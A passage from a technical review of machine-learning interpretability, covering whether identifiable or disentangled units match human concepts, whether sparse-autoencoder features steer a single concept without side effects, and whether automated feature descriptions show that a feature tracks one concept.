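Training with labels doesn't guarantee that a unit encodes only the concept it is named after, either. *GlanceNets* describes an experiment that used labels to train one unit for the handwritten digit 4 and another for 5. Those two units then helped predict whether *other* digits were odd or even, clearly better than guessing. Marconato and colleagues use the term concept leakage for cases like this, where a unit carries information you wouldn't expect from its name. They prove that aligned units can't leak, because the first condition excludes everything except the named factor.

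### From identified to meaningful

An identifiability theorem can prove that a method recovers each factor individually, but it doesn't guarantee that people can name those factors. Moran and Aragam make this point with PCA, whose factors are well defined but often lack a clear interpretation.

In the orchard example, redness and size rise together. If both have the same variance, PCA returns redness plus size as the first component and redness minus size as the second. Both are determined up to sign, and more data give the same result. Someone might interpret the first as ripeness, but the second measures how much redder an apple is than expected for its size, and few people have a word or a use for that.

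Moran and Aragam ask separately whether a factor can be interpreted at all and whether it then corresponds to something meaningful. Identifiability helps with the first question. In genetics, for instance, if a stable factor affects a group of genes that share a biological function, researchers can use those genes to interpret it. The second question has no formal answer, because what is meaningful depends on the context. Even "size" can refer to an object, a file or a population. Researchers therefore use outside information, such as labels or descriptions of how the data were collected.

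The inference from identifiability to alignment holds if the factors are the person's own concepts. A method that recovers each factor up to order and a smooth invertible distortion then produces aligned units, because such a distortion either always increases or always decreases. *GlanceNets* states without qualification that identifiability entails alignment, but only after assuming that the user understands the relevant factors. The 2023 paper drops this assumption and distinguishes identifiability, which concerns the factors, from alignment, which concerns the person's concepts.

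Some newer work still fails to separate the two. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) aim to give interpretable image generators a theoretical foundation. They prove that one can recover the hidden visual concepts individually if, among other conditions, the links between simpler and more abstract concepts are sparse. The result is useful for anyone who wants to change one thing in an image without changing the rest. But their definition of success only requires each recovered variable to be an invertible function of one true variable. Readout B meets that definition, and so would a perfect recovery of variables that nobody recognises.

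### Theorems about "human-interpretable concepts" in language models

Language models learn only to predict the next token, yet researchers find directions in them for sentiment, language and gender. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theorem to explain this. They assume that hidden discrete variables *c*, which they call human-interpretable concepts, generate both the context *x* and the next token *y*. The theorem says that the model's final representation of the context is approximately

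$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)]_i + b.$$

The brackets contain the logarithm of the probability of each *combination* of concept values, given the context. For the sixteen objects, the list would have sixteen entries, one for each pair of colour and size, much like Readout C. *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a constant.

The proof first shows, without referring to concepts, that a model that predicts perfectly must have a representation *f*(*x*) that is linear in the log odds of the next token. A language model scores each token by multiplying *f*(*x*) with that token's weights, so the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is a weighted sum of the entries of *f*(*x*). With enough tokens whose weights differ in independent ways, one can solve for *f*(*x*) from these log ratios.

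Getting from tokens to concepts requires stronger conditions. The context and next token together must nearly determine the hidden variables. There must also be a set of reference tokens, one more than the number of dimensions in the representation, that can be swapped for one another with little change in the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues find this second condition intuitive because a token usually reflects only a few concepts and each concept can appear in many tokens. It is more plausible for "the" and "of" than for "goal" and "senate", and a representation with thousands of dimensions needs thousands of such tokens.

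Even if all the conditions hold, the paper assumes that the hidden variables are human-interpretable rather than proving it. Suppose the hidden variables are whether a text is in French and whether it is formal. If we replace the second with "French or formal, but not both", the new pair has the same four combinations under different labels. The list of log-probabilities then contains the same four numbers in a different order, and the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer formality to a variable that no reader has ever thought of. The paper's simulations unintentionally illustrate this. Their hidden variables were randomly connected binary variables with no meaning for anyone, but linear classifiers could still read them from the trained representations.

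The theorem doesn't separate the concepts either. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, and a matrix that maps 134 million numbers to a few thousand can't in general be inverted. Liu and colleagues leave the extraction of single concepts to future work.

Their experiments on real language models used 27 yes-or-no concepts that other researchers had chosen. For each concept, they computed the difference between the representations of contrasting examples and trained a linear classifier on the same examples. Each difference aligned with the classifier for the same concept and much less with the other 26. The alignment within each concept is unsurprising, because both directions came from the same examples, but the weaker alignment across concepts is informative. They also searched four types of SAE for the feature that best matched each concept. The average correlation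 stayed below 0.8 for all four, even though picking the best match tends to inflate it. These tests support the claim that language models represent many concepts that people have. They can't show that a model's representations are generally human-interpretable, because people chose the concepts beforehand.

Other theorems in this area define concepts so broadly that a concept need not be familiar to people. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) uses a geometric definition, in which a concept divides a hidden space into parallel flat slices, one for each value. Colour qualifies if all red objects lie in one slice and all blue ones in another. But *c* + *s* also qualifies, since the objects with *c* + *s* = 5 lie on a line parallel to the line of objects with *c* + *s* = 6. The method picks out colour because of the data it is given. According to Moran and Aragam, it learns from separate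 data sets for different concepts, so the concepts get their meaning from somebody's choice of which data sets to collect.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) has an even weaker identifiability result. It assumes that a family of tasks depends on a few shared directions, and concludes that the data determine the subspace those directions span, but determine the axes within it only up to rotation. If the tasks depend on colour and size, the method can find the plane that contains both, but any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane fits equally well. The paper says that the meaningful target is the subspace rather than a particular set of axes, although people usually give names to axes.

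In language models, the difference between the representations of "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all next-token predictors with the same output probabilities or in none of them. This could explain why different language models share such patterns. However, models can also share a direction that no person would recognise, so agreement between models does not show that people can name a feature.

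### What people could do with the units

The only direct way to find out whether people understand a representation is to have them use it. Chang and colleagues did this in 2009 with topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics, each a list of words with probabilities. They showed people a topic's most probable words with one outsider mixed in and asked them to find the outsider, which is easy if the other words belong together. Models that predicted unseen documents better did not reliably produce more coherent topics, and some produced less coherent ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite the study as a warning that people can impose meaning on arbitrary clusters by labelling them.

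*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) took a similar approach to testing disentanglement. Participants saw two pictures and five sliders, one for each unit of a model. They had to move the sliders until the first picture matched the second, and could skip a puzzle after 30 seconds. The researchers expected people to do this faster and more reliably if they understood what each slider meant.

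The study used two artificial data sets. dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in type, size, rotation and position. Sinelines contains curves, each the sum of a straight line and a wave. For both, the study compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. Ninety people took part online, fifteen for each combination of data set and task, and each person tried all three models. The table gives the disentanglement score *D* and the share of reconstruction puzzles that people solved.

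| Data set | Measure | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | *D* | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| dSprites | Puzzles solved | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Sinelines | *D* | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines | Puzzles solved | 34% | 63% | 83% |

The differences between the autoencoder and the true factors are large and remain significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. Interviews with a few other participants suggest that the differences arose because people understood the true factors better. One person named the dSprites sliders almost at once when they controlled the true factors, but people using the autoencoder gave up trying to work out what the sliders meant and nudged them while watching the match percentage. This is good evidence that disentangled units can be easier for people to use, and it counts against the claim that disentanglement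 has nothing to do with interpretability.

It is weaker evidence that disentanglement itself helped. The true factors were separate, but they were also familiar properties such as size and position, mostly on scales that run in one direction. Unlike Readout B, none of the models separated the factors and then scrambled their values. Marconato and colleagues would predict that people do worse with such a model than with the true factors, even though both have a perfect *D*.

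In the study's second task, people saw one picture and had to guess whether a hidden unit was low, medium or high, using sample pictures for comparison. The models no longer differed clearly. On Sinelines, people who compared grouped samples were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, although this reversal was not significant after the correction. Rotation was especially hard because a shape turned by almost nothing looks like one turned by almost 360 degrees, and scores on such periodic factors were close to the one in three expected from guessing. The wave's frequency was also hard to judge because it has almost no visible effect when the wave is very shallow. A true factor can therefore be difficult to read from examples even when it has its own slider. Participants also said that they matched pictures by eye without working out what the unit meant, so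 a high score on this task doesn't necessarily show understanding.

Ross and colleagues then tested 105 new participants on handwritten digits, whose true factors nobody knows. People solved 38% of puzzles with a five-unit autoencoder, 62% with a model trained to make its units independent, and 73% with a model that had also learned from digit labels. With only fifteen people per model, the increase from 38% to 62% is suggestive at best. In interviews, all ten participants found the labelled model easier to understand than the autoencoder, largely because it let them choose the digit. Part of its advantage therefore came from people having labelled which digit each image showed.

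All these models had five or ten units. Ross and colleagues expect people to struggle with a hundred units, unless only a few matter at a time. SAEs are built to activate only a few features on any input, but the study doesn't show whether that would make a dictionary of millions of features usable.

### Does a name need identification?

Researchers who work on identifiability accept that a guarantee doesn't make a unit meaningful, but they argue that names without a guarantee are unstable. If an equally good solution blends the "speech" and "music" units, as in the earlier example, those names describe only what one run happened to produce. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues would name only what stays the same in every equally good solution. For the same reason, they hold that even an interpretable SAE feature isn't necessarily unique or identifiable. Kong and colleagues warn that interpretations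 without theoretical support risk being subjective.

The strength of this reply depends on what the name is for. Someone who has the units *c* and *s* can name both, predict them and use them to sort fruit, even though *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* would have reconstructed the data equally well. The map reader can likewise use either set of coordinates. Identification becomes necessary when the name has to carry over to another training run, or when someone claims that the network or the data are themselves divided into colour and size. Published claims about features are often of this second kind.

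In the reply, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also propose coining a word when a unit is identified but nobody has a name for it, since a network may contain stable structure for which people have no vocabulary. One participant in the digit study had already met this problem with sliders whose effect they felt they understood but for which there was "not an agreed upon word".

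## Does a unit that responds to one concept control only that concept?

Someone who finds a unit that responds to positive sentiment may want to raise its activation to make a text more positive without changing its topic or tense. Researchers disagree about whether a unit's responding to only one concept is good evidence that it controls only that concept.

If a network keeps each concept in its own direction, and later layers read the concept from there, then changing one direction should change only one concept. In one encouraging case, Templeton and colleagues identified a Golden Gate Bridge feature by looking at what activated it, then used it to make the model talk about the bridge.

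On the sceptical view, an SAE feature can respond to one concept but control more than one. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, but steering adds its decoder direction, and the later layers determine how that changes the output. Training links the encoder and the decoder only through the loss. In the orchard, red apples are usually large. Suppose an SAE has a feature for colour and none for size. The SAE then reconstructs its input better if the colour feature's decoder direction also adds some size, so steering with that feature would change both colour and size even though it responds only to colour.

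### Four concepts in generated sentences

To test this, Mueller and colleagues used their grammar to generate more than 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar could also set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, anywhere from 0 to 1. The researchers varied this correlation only in the SAEs' training text and left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged.

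The study compared several types of SAE, including the standard ReLU SAE, a Top-K SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, and the sparse shift autoencoder. Probes trained with labels, included to show how much a supervised method could recover, tracked the concepts much better than any SAE. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation between concepts exceeded 0.5, but the sparse shift autoencoders maintained their performance until the two concepts always occurred together.

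As reported earlier, disentanglement was high and completeness low, so most features mattered for only one concept but each concept was spread over many features. To find out how many, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. The probes' performance levelled off at around ten features per concept for most SAE types, but was still improving at fifty for the ReLU type.

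Based on these scores, they expected that a single feature might be too weak to control its concept in every context but would not affect the other concepts.

### Steering one concept moves the others

For each concept value, such as "positive" or "past", Mueller and colleagues picked one feature and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value. The log-odds of the intended value usually rose, but those of many unrelated values also changed.

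Two scores summarise the result. Let $e_{ij}$ be the size of the change in value *j*, up or down, when someone steers the feature for value *i*. Then

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{e_{ii}}{\sum_j e_{ij}}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{e_{ii}}{\sum_j e_{ji}},$$

where the sums cover only values of *other* concepts. For "positive", they leave out "neutral" and "negative", which have to become less likely when "positive" becomes more likely. Selectivity is high if the feature changes little else, and independence is high if features for other concepts barely change this value.

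Neither score has an upper limit, which makes them easy to misread. A perfectly selective unit would have infinite selectivity. In the two-neuron layer that outputs *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, adding 1 to the first neuron raises colour and size by half a level each. Applying the formula to these levels gives the neuron a selectivity of 0.5/0.5 = 1, although it controls both factors equally.

The table gives some of the averages, with the best single score in brackets.

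| SAE type | Correlation in training text | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.21 (0.51) |

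A feature with a selectivity of 0.30 has side effects that add up to 3.3 times its intended effect. There are seven to nine values of other concepts, so each moves by about 0.4 times as much as the intended one on average. (The sum also makes things look a bit worse than they are, because it counts a shift in tense twice, once for "present" and once for "past".)

The researchers conclude from the high best scores that the SAEs recover at least one concept selectively. That is generous for most rows. For example, the best score for the ReLU type on Pythia is 0.89, which means the side effects together are larger than the intended effect. Only the 2.74 in the last row looks fairly selective, with side effects that total 36% of the intended effect.

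That score came from an SAE trained on text in which the concepts were strongly correlated, which should have made them harder to separate. On Gemma, the same correlation lowered selectivity slightly. Overall, the correlation made little difference, so it can't be the main reason features affect several concepts.

The probes might be part of the reason. The researchers checked that each probe predicted its own concept well and the others only at chance. But if voice and tense vary independently, any accurate voice probe will predict tense only at chance, so confirming this adds little. The check also covers only activations that real sentences produce, and steering a feature to five times its maximum probably pushes activations outside that range. A probe could then register a change in tense that would never appear in the model's text. The paper also includes a few examples of generated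 text. In one, the researchers raised "science" and Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had congenital heart disease. These examples confirm that steering changes the text, but there are too few to measure side effects.

### Why the effects add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, one for the measured concept and one for an unrelated concept. Adding the two separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) between 0.93 and 1.00.

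It may seem odd that features can disturb each other's concepts and still combine so neatly. The two-neuron layer shows how this works:

| Change to the layer | Effect on colour | Effect on size |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first neuron | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Add 1 to the second neuron | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Add 1 to both | +1 | 0 |

Each effect in the last row is exactly the sum of the two above it, although neither neuron is selective. Additivity means only that each change has the same effect whether or not the other is made.

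A network with many nonlinear layers needn't behave like this, but it does for small changes. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives the approximation. If φ is some later quantity in the network and *h* the current activation vector, adding α times the direction *d* changes φ by about

$$\alpha\, \nabla\varphi(h) \cdot d.$$

The gradient ∇φ lists how sensitive φ is to each entry of *h*. For two directions, the formula adds one term for each. A direction has side effects whenever it overlaps with the gradients of several concepts, which the formula allows.

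Five times a feature's maximum is a large change, so the near-perfect fit is informative for the SAEs on the middle layers. It is less informative for the sparse shift autoencoders, which the researchers trained on the last layer. The linear probes take their input from that same layer, so the effects of steering there would add up simply because the probes are linear.

Additivity also doesn't show that features act on non-overlapping subspaces, although the paper calls it "disjointness" and interprets it as evidence that they do. In the two-neuron layer, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, since they are only 45 degrees apart. The first raises colour and size by 0.5 each, the second raises colour by 1, and together they raise colour by 1.5 and size by 0.5, which is again the exact sum. Additivity does let someone who has measured each feature's side effects predict those of a combination,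 and perhaps choose a second feature that cancels the side effects of the first.

This may not carry over to generated text. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three nearly perpendicular features in the language model Qwen3-1.7B, labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Instructions for making tomato soup or changing a tyre stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed, but became grammatical text full of placeholders when all three were. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 texts generated with all three suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the activations were changed by the same amount in random directions, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the damage.

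Two edits that are harmless individually can be harmful together, even when their effects on the log-odds add exactly. Suppose the right word leads its nearest rival by 1 point, and suppressing either of two features shrinks the lead by 0.6. Suppressing one leaves the right word ahead by 0.4, but suppressing both puts the rival ahead by 0.2.

### Features that detect and features that control

Steering might also work poorly because researchers steer the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that produce it in the output.

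They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. They find these tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the direction. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. For the *output score*, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and measure how far the 20 tokens rise in rank and probability.

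One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

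In a random sample of 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, most features had either a high input score or a high output score, with the other score near zero. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. A few features scored high on both but tended to produce words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, steering a "contact" feature filled the text with "lenses".

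When the researchers excluded features with low output scores, the average number of listed tokens in the steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This result is partly circular, since the output score measures the effect on the same tokens. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text, is a fairer test. In the researchers' own run at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, selection raised the SAEs' score from 0.29 to 0.55, about a 1.9-fold improvement. At layer 31, the improvement was only 1.2-fold. The paper reports a nearly threefold improvement at layer 20 because it compares 0.55 with AxBench's published score of 0.19. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored 1.07.

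Newer work supports the distinction between detection and control, though it is less favourable to SAEs. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) built single features for concepts chosen in advance, across ten language models and 15 tasks. Features based on differences between activations were best at detecting the concepts, while features based on gradients, which show what change would make a given word more likely, were best at controlling the output.

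They attribute this partly to timing. One can detect whether a text uses "she" or "he" from the activations after the word appears, but making the model write "she" requires changing the activations before that point. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because choosing SAE features from the earlier activations helped only moderately.

SAE features had the weakest effect on the output of all the methods in this comparison. But the researchers chose the features by how well they detected the concept, which Arad and colleagues advise against, so the result doesn't refute the case for choosing features by their effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that correlation with a behaviour is a poor way to choose features, and suggests steering several split features together. This suggestion fits the finding that capturing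 one concept takes about ten features.

Better feature selection makes steering stronger, but not necessarily more selective. The output score measures whether a feature promotes its own tokens, but doesn't measure its effects on other concepts. Mueller and colleagues also compared choosing features by their correlation with the concept and by their estimated effect on the output. Choosing by effect gave much larger changes but slightly lower selectivity and independence. They suggest that this is because the method selects only for a large effect, regardless of whether the feature also affects other concepts.

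### Attempts to reduce interference

If features interfere with each other because their directions overlap, making the directions nearly perpendicular can help. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add a penalty for overlap to SAE training. Suppose every direction has length 1 and a later layer reads each feature with a weighted sum along its direction. Raising feature *j* by δ then changes the reading of feature *k* by δ times the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, the reading of *k* changes by half of δ, and at 90 degrees it doesn't change. With more features than neurons, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so the penalty can only reduce the average overlap.

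The researchers inserted such an SAE into Gemma-2-2B, adapted the model to it, and swapped the feature for one man's first name with the feature for another while the model solved arithmetic problems. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the model's accuracy didn't change significantly.

The evidence on side effects is less clear. With the strongest penalty, the rest of the solution stayed slightly closer to the original text than it did with no penalty, but with two weaker penalties it moved further away. The researchers acknowledge that a different name shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so this is an easy test. They also retrained the model around the SAE, so the experiment shows that one can build a model with more separate features, not that the original model had them.

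Perpendicular directions also don't guarantee that each feature controls one concept. The two neurons of Readout A are exactly perpendicular, but each changes both colour and size.

Other methods change how the model is steered, without changing the model itself. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) searches for a new activation that has the desired amount of the target feature with the least expected change along other directions. It weights those directions by how the model's activations normally vary, whereas adding a vector treats them all alike. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on steering vectors to split a mixed vector into parts with distinguishable effects. This is a weaker goal than finding parts with selective effects, because two parts can each affect several concepts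 in recognisably different proportions.

It may be easier to avoid the worst features. Duan measured the side effects of 300 SAE features in each of four models and predicted them from properties such as how many other directions lie nearby. Features predicted to have fewer side effects did behave better on new text, but the improvement varied by model. In GPT-2, their effects were more consistent across contexts and disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia, only consistency clearly improved, while in Llama, only the disturbance to other features clearly fell. In Gemma, the benefit was partial.

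### Larger models and ordinary text

The experiment on generated sentences covers only four concepts, all of them categories, in two small models and a narrow kind of text. Ong, Sim and colleagues tested a much wider range in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They steered three models with up to 12 billion parameters towards behaviours such as thoroughness and concision, and had another language model rate the generated text for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

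Some of these links are unavoidable, because a more thorough answer can hardly be more concise. Under steering, a single pattern explains 64% of the variation, and much of that reflects a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. In text without steering, the strongest pattern explains only about 10%, so steering seems to link the behaviours more tightly than usual.

The study used difference-in-means vectors, so it doesn't directly show how selective SAE features are in larger models. But it is evidence that side effects aren't limited to artificial sentences or to probes. It also casts doubt on using geometry to prevent side effects, because the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in them. Similarity also can't explain why some effects have opposite signs when the steered and measured traits are swapped. Steering one model towards thoroughness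 made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that some SAE features affect several output dimensions, so steering one direction may also change related outputs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares a wider range of steering methods and finds that side effects generally grow as steering gets stronger. In this comparison, no method that edits activations offered a consistently better trade-off between effect and side effects than plain prompting, possibly because prompting uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

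## Does a good description show that a feature tracks one concept?

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect one by one, so researchers have a language model describe each feature and then test how well the description predicts the feature's activations on new text. They call this automated interpretation, and they often cite high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the network uses.

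### From activations to a scored description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single neurons. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

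Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short excerpts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
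3. Give a language model the description and a new set of excerpts, and ask which of them activate the feature.

One of their features was active on phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The model described it as active on prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of returning.

Paulo and colleagues call the test in the third step "detection". In a variant called "fuzzing", they mark some tokens in each excerpt, and the model judges whether they marked the right ones. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as predicting every activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested each description on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. Their score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

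A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active on texts like those in the test. But the description may cover several concepts, and the network may have learned none of them.

### Descriptions with two triggers

Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. Suppose the description is just "mentions of Socrates" and the test uses 100 random tokens. The chance that they include neither trigger is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If they include neither, the language model answers "inactive" every time and gets a perfect score. The description "mentions of tomato soup" would get the same score if the tokens didn't mention tomato soup either.

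Tests like the one with 50 active and 50 inactive texts avoid this problem. But they may still miss the second trigger, Los Angeles, if Socrates activates the feature more strongly and all the active texts come from the feature's strongest activations. The table gives the scores that two descriptions of this feature would get.

| Test texts | "Socrates" | "Socrates or Los Angeles" |
|---|---|---|
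| 100 random tokens, with neither trigger among them | 100% | 100% |
| 25 about Socrates, 25 about Los Angeles, 50 inactive | 75% | 100% |
| 50 strongest activations, all about Socrates, and 50 inactive | 100% | 100% |

Balanced sampling shows that the description "Socrates" is incomplete, but not that the feature is mixed, because the complete description scores 100%, just as "Socrates" would for a feature that responds only to Socrates.

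Real descriptions can also combine unrelated triggers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) include a description that covers both the word "security" and "oz", which is probably short for ounces.

Penalising long descriptions would help only a little. "Socrates or Plato" names two triggers, but most people would accept "Greek philosophers" as one concept. A single word can also have unrelated meanings, like "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on such words responded about equally to two different meanings. The description "the word bank" could perfectly predict when such a feature activates, but whether the feature tracks one concept depends on whether a word counts as a concept.

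Ait Hou and Hwa also found a feature in a GPT-2 SAE whose public label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", although it is active on 47.5% of inputs. It responds about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". They conclude that it encodes word form. But a unit that responds to so many different words can't identify any of them, so it may track something more general. A balanced test should give this label a low score, since few of the texts that activate the feature would match the label. A label without a score is therefore weaker evidence than one with a good score.

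### Giving more weight to dominant features

Even if every score were accurate, their average could be misleading because, as noted earlier, a few features can supply much of the activation.

Zhang and Wang therefore grouped features by dominance, meaning the share of the total activation that a feature supplies on an input *x*:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

They averaged this share over many inputs and divided each dictionary's features into four equal groups, from most to least dominant. To test a feature's description, they gave a language model three excerpts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and asked it to rank them using only the description. A random guess is right one time in six. Every question includes an excerpt with relatively high activation, so the model can no longer answer "inactive" every time.

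This test covered more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The model ranked the excerpts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse in about 65% of the SAEs. The gap was about five percentage points in Top-K SAEs, while two other types showed no significant gap.

The average gap is small, and a ranking test doesn't measure purity directly. A description like "Socrates or Los Angeles" could still produce correct rankings, and a pure feature could score badly if the strength of its response is hard to predict. Zhang and Wang have better evidence from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, so they didn't need a language model as judge. There too, dominant features less often activated for only one concept.

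### Describable features from random networks

If a high score showed that an SAE had found something the network learned, SAEs trained on an untrained network should score badly. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on several randomised versions. One was the model before any training. For the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens at its input and output.

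The control used the trained network but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, so the network had no consistent way to recognise a token.

They scored 100 features from each SAE with fuzzing and measured the AUROC, the probability that the judging model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the problem was worse at larger scale.

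The control shows that the procedure doesn't give everything a high score. Random weights can preserve a lot of structure in the input. If the input vectors are sparse sums *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are directions and *z* gives their amounts, a random matrix *W* turns them into (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not the amounts, so an SAE may still be able to recover the amounts. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and find some evidence that random networks make their inputs sparser.

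The features themselves differed more than the scores. For each feature, the researchers measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples. *H* is 0 if only one token activates the feature. In trained networks it rose in later layers, while in randomised ones it stayed low. Typical features of the randomised networks responded to "small", "tasks" or "trainers", the last of which covered tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Only the trained network had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

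The result prompted comparisons with a study in which a brain scan appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, commenters quoted Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs for GPT-4. Gao blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Another commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, since the description only has to name the token. The thread also includes a quoted passage about a 2023 experiment in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random one-layer network. They found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others.

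These replies are consistent with the later version of the paper, which says that SAEs may still find meaningful features in trained networks. A feature for the word "small" may also respond to just one thing. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against inferring monosemanticity from a good description than against inferring that the network *learned* the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead and left the network, Gemma-2-2B, intact. In one version, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This SAE's features scored 88% on average, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE's.

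This result is less surprising given that the test concerns when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder could train freely. The limit on the decoder is also fairly loose. In this network's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, but a decoder direction can stay within the limit and still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. The score therefore drops when the encoder is random, but it is a poor check on the decoder directions, which are used for steering. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs in general.

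### Names that change with the data

A description that fits a unit on one collection of texts can also fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before SAEs became common. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

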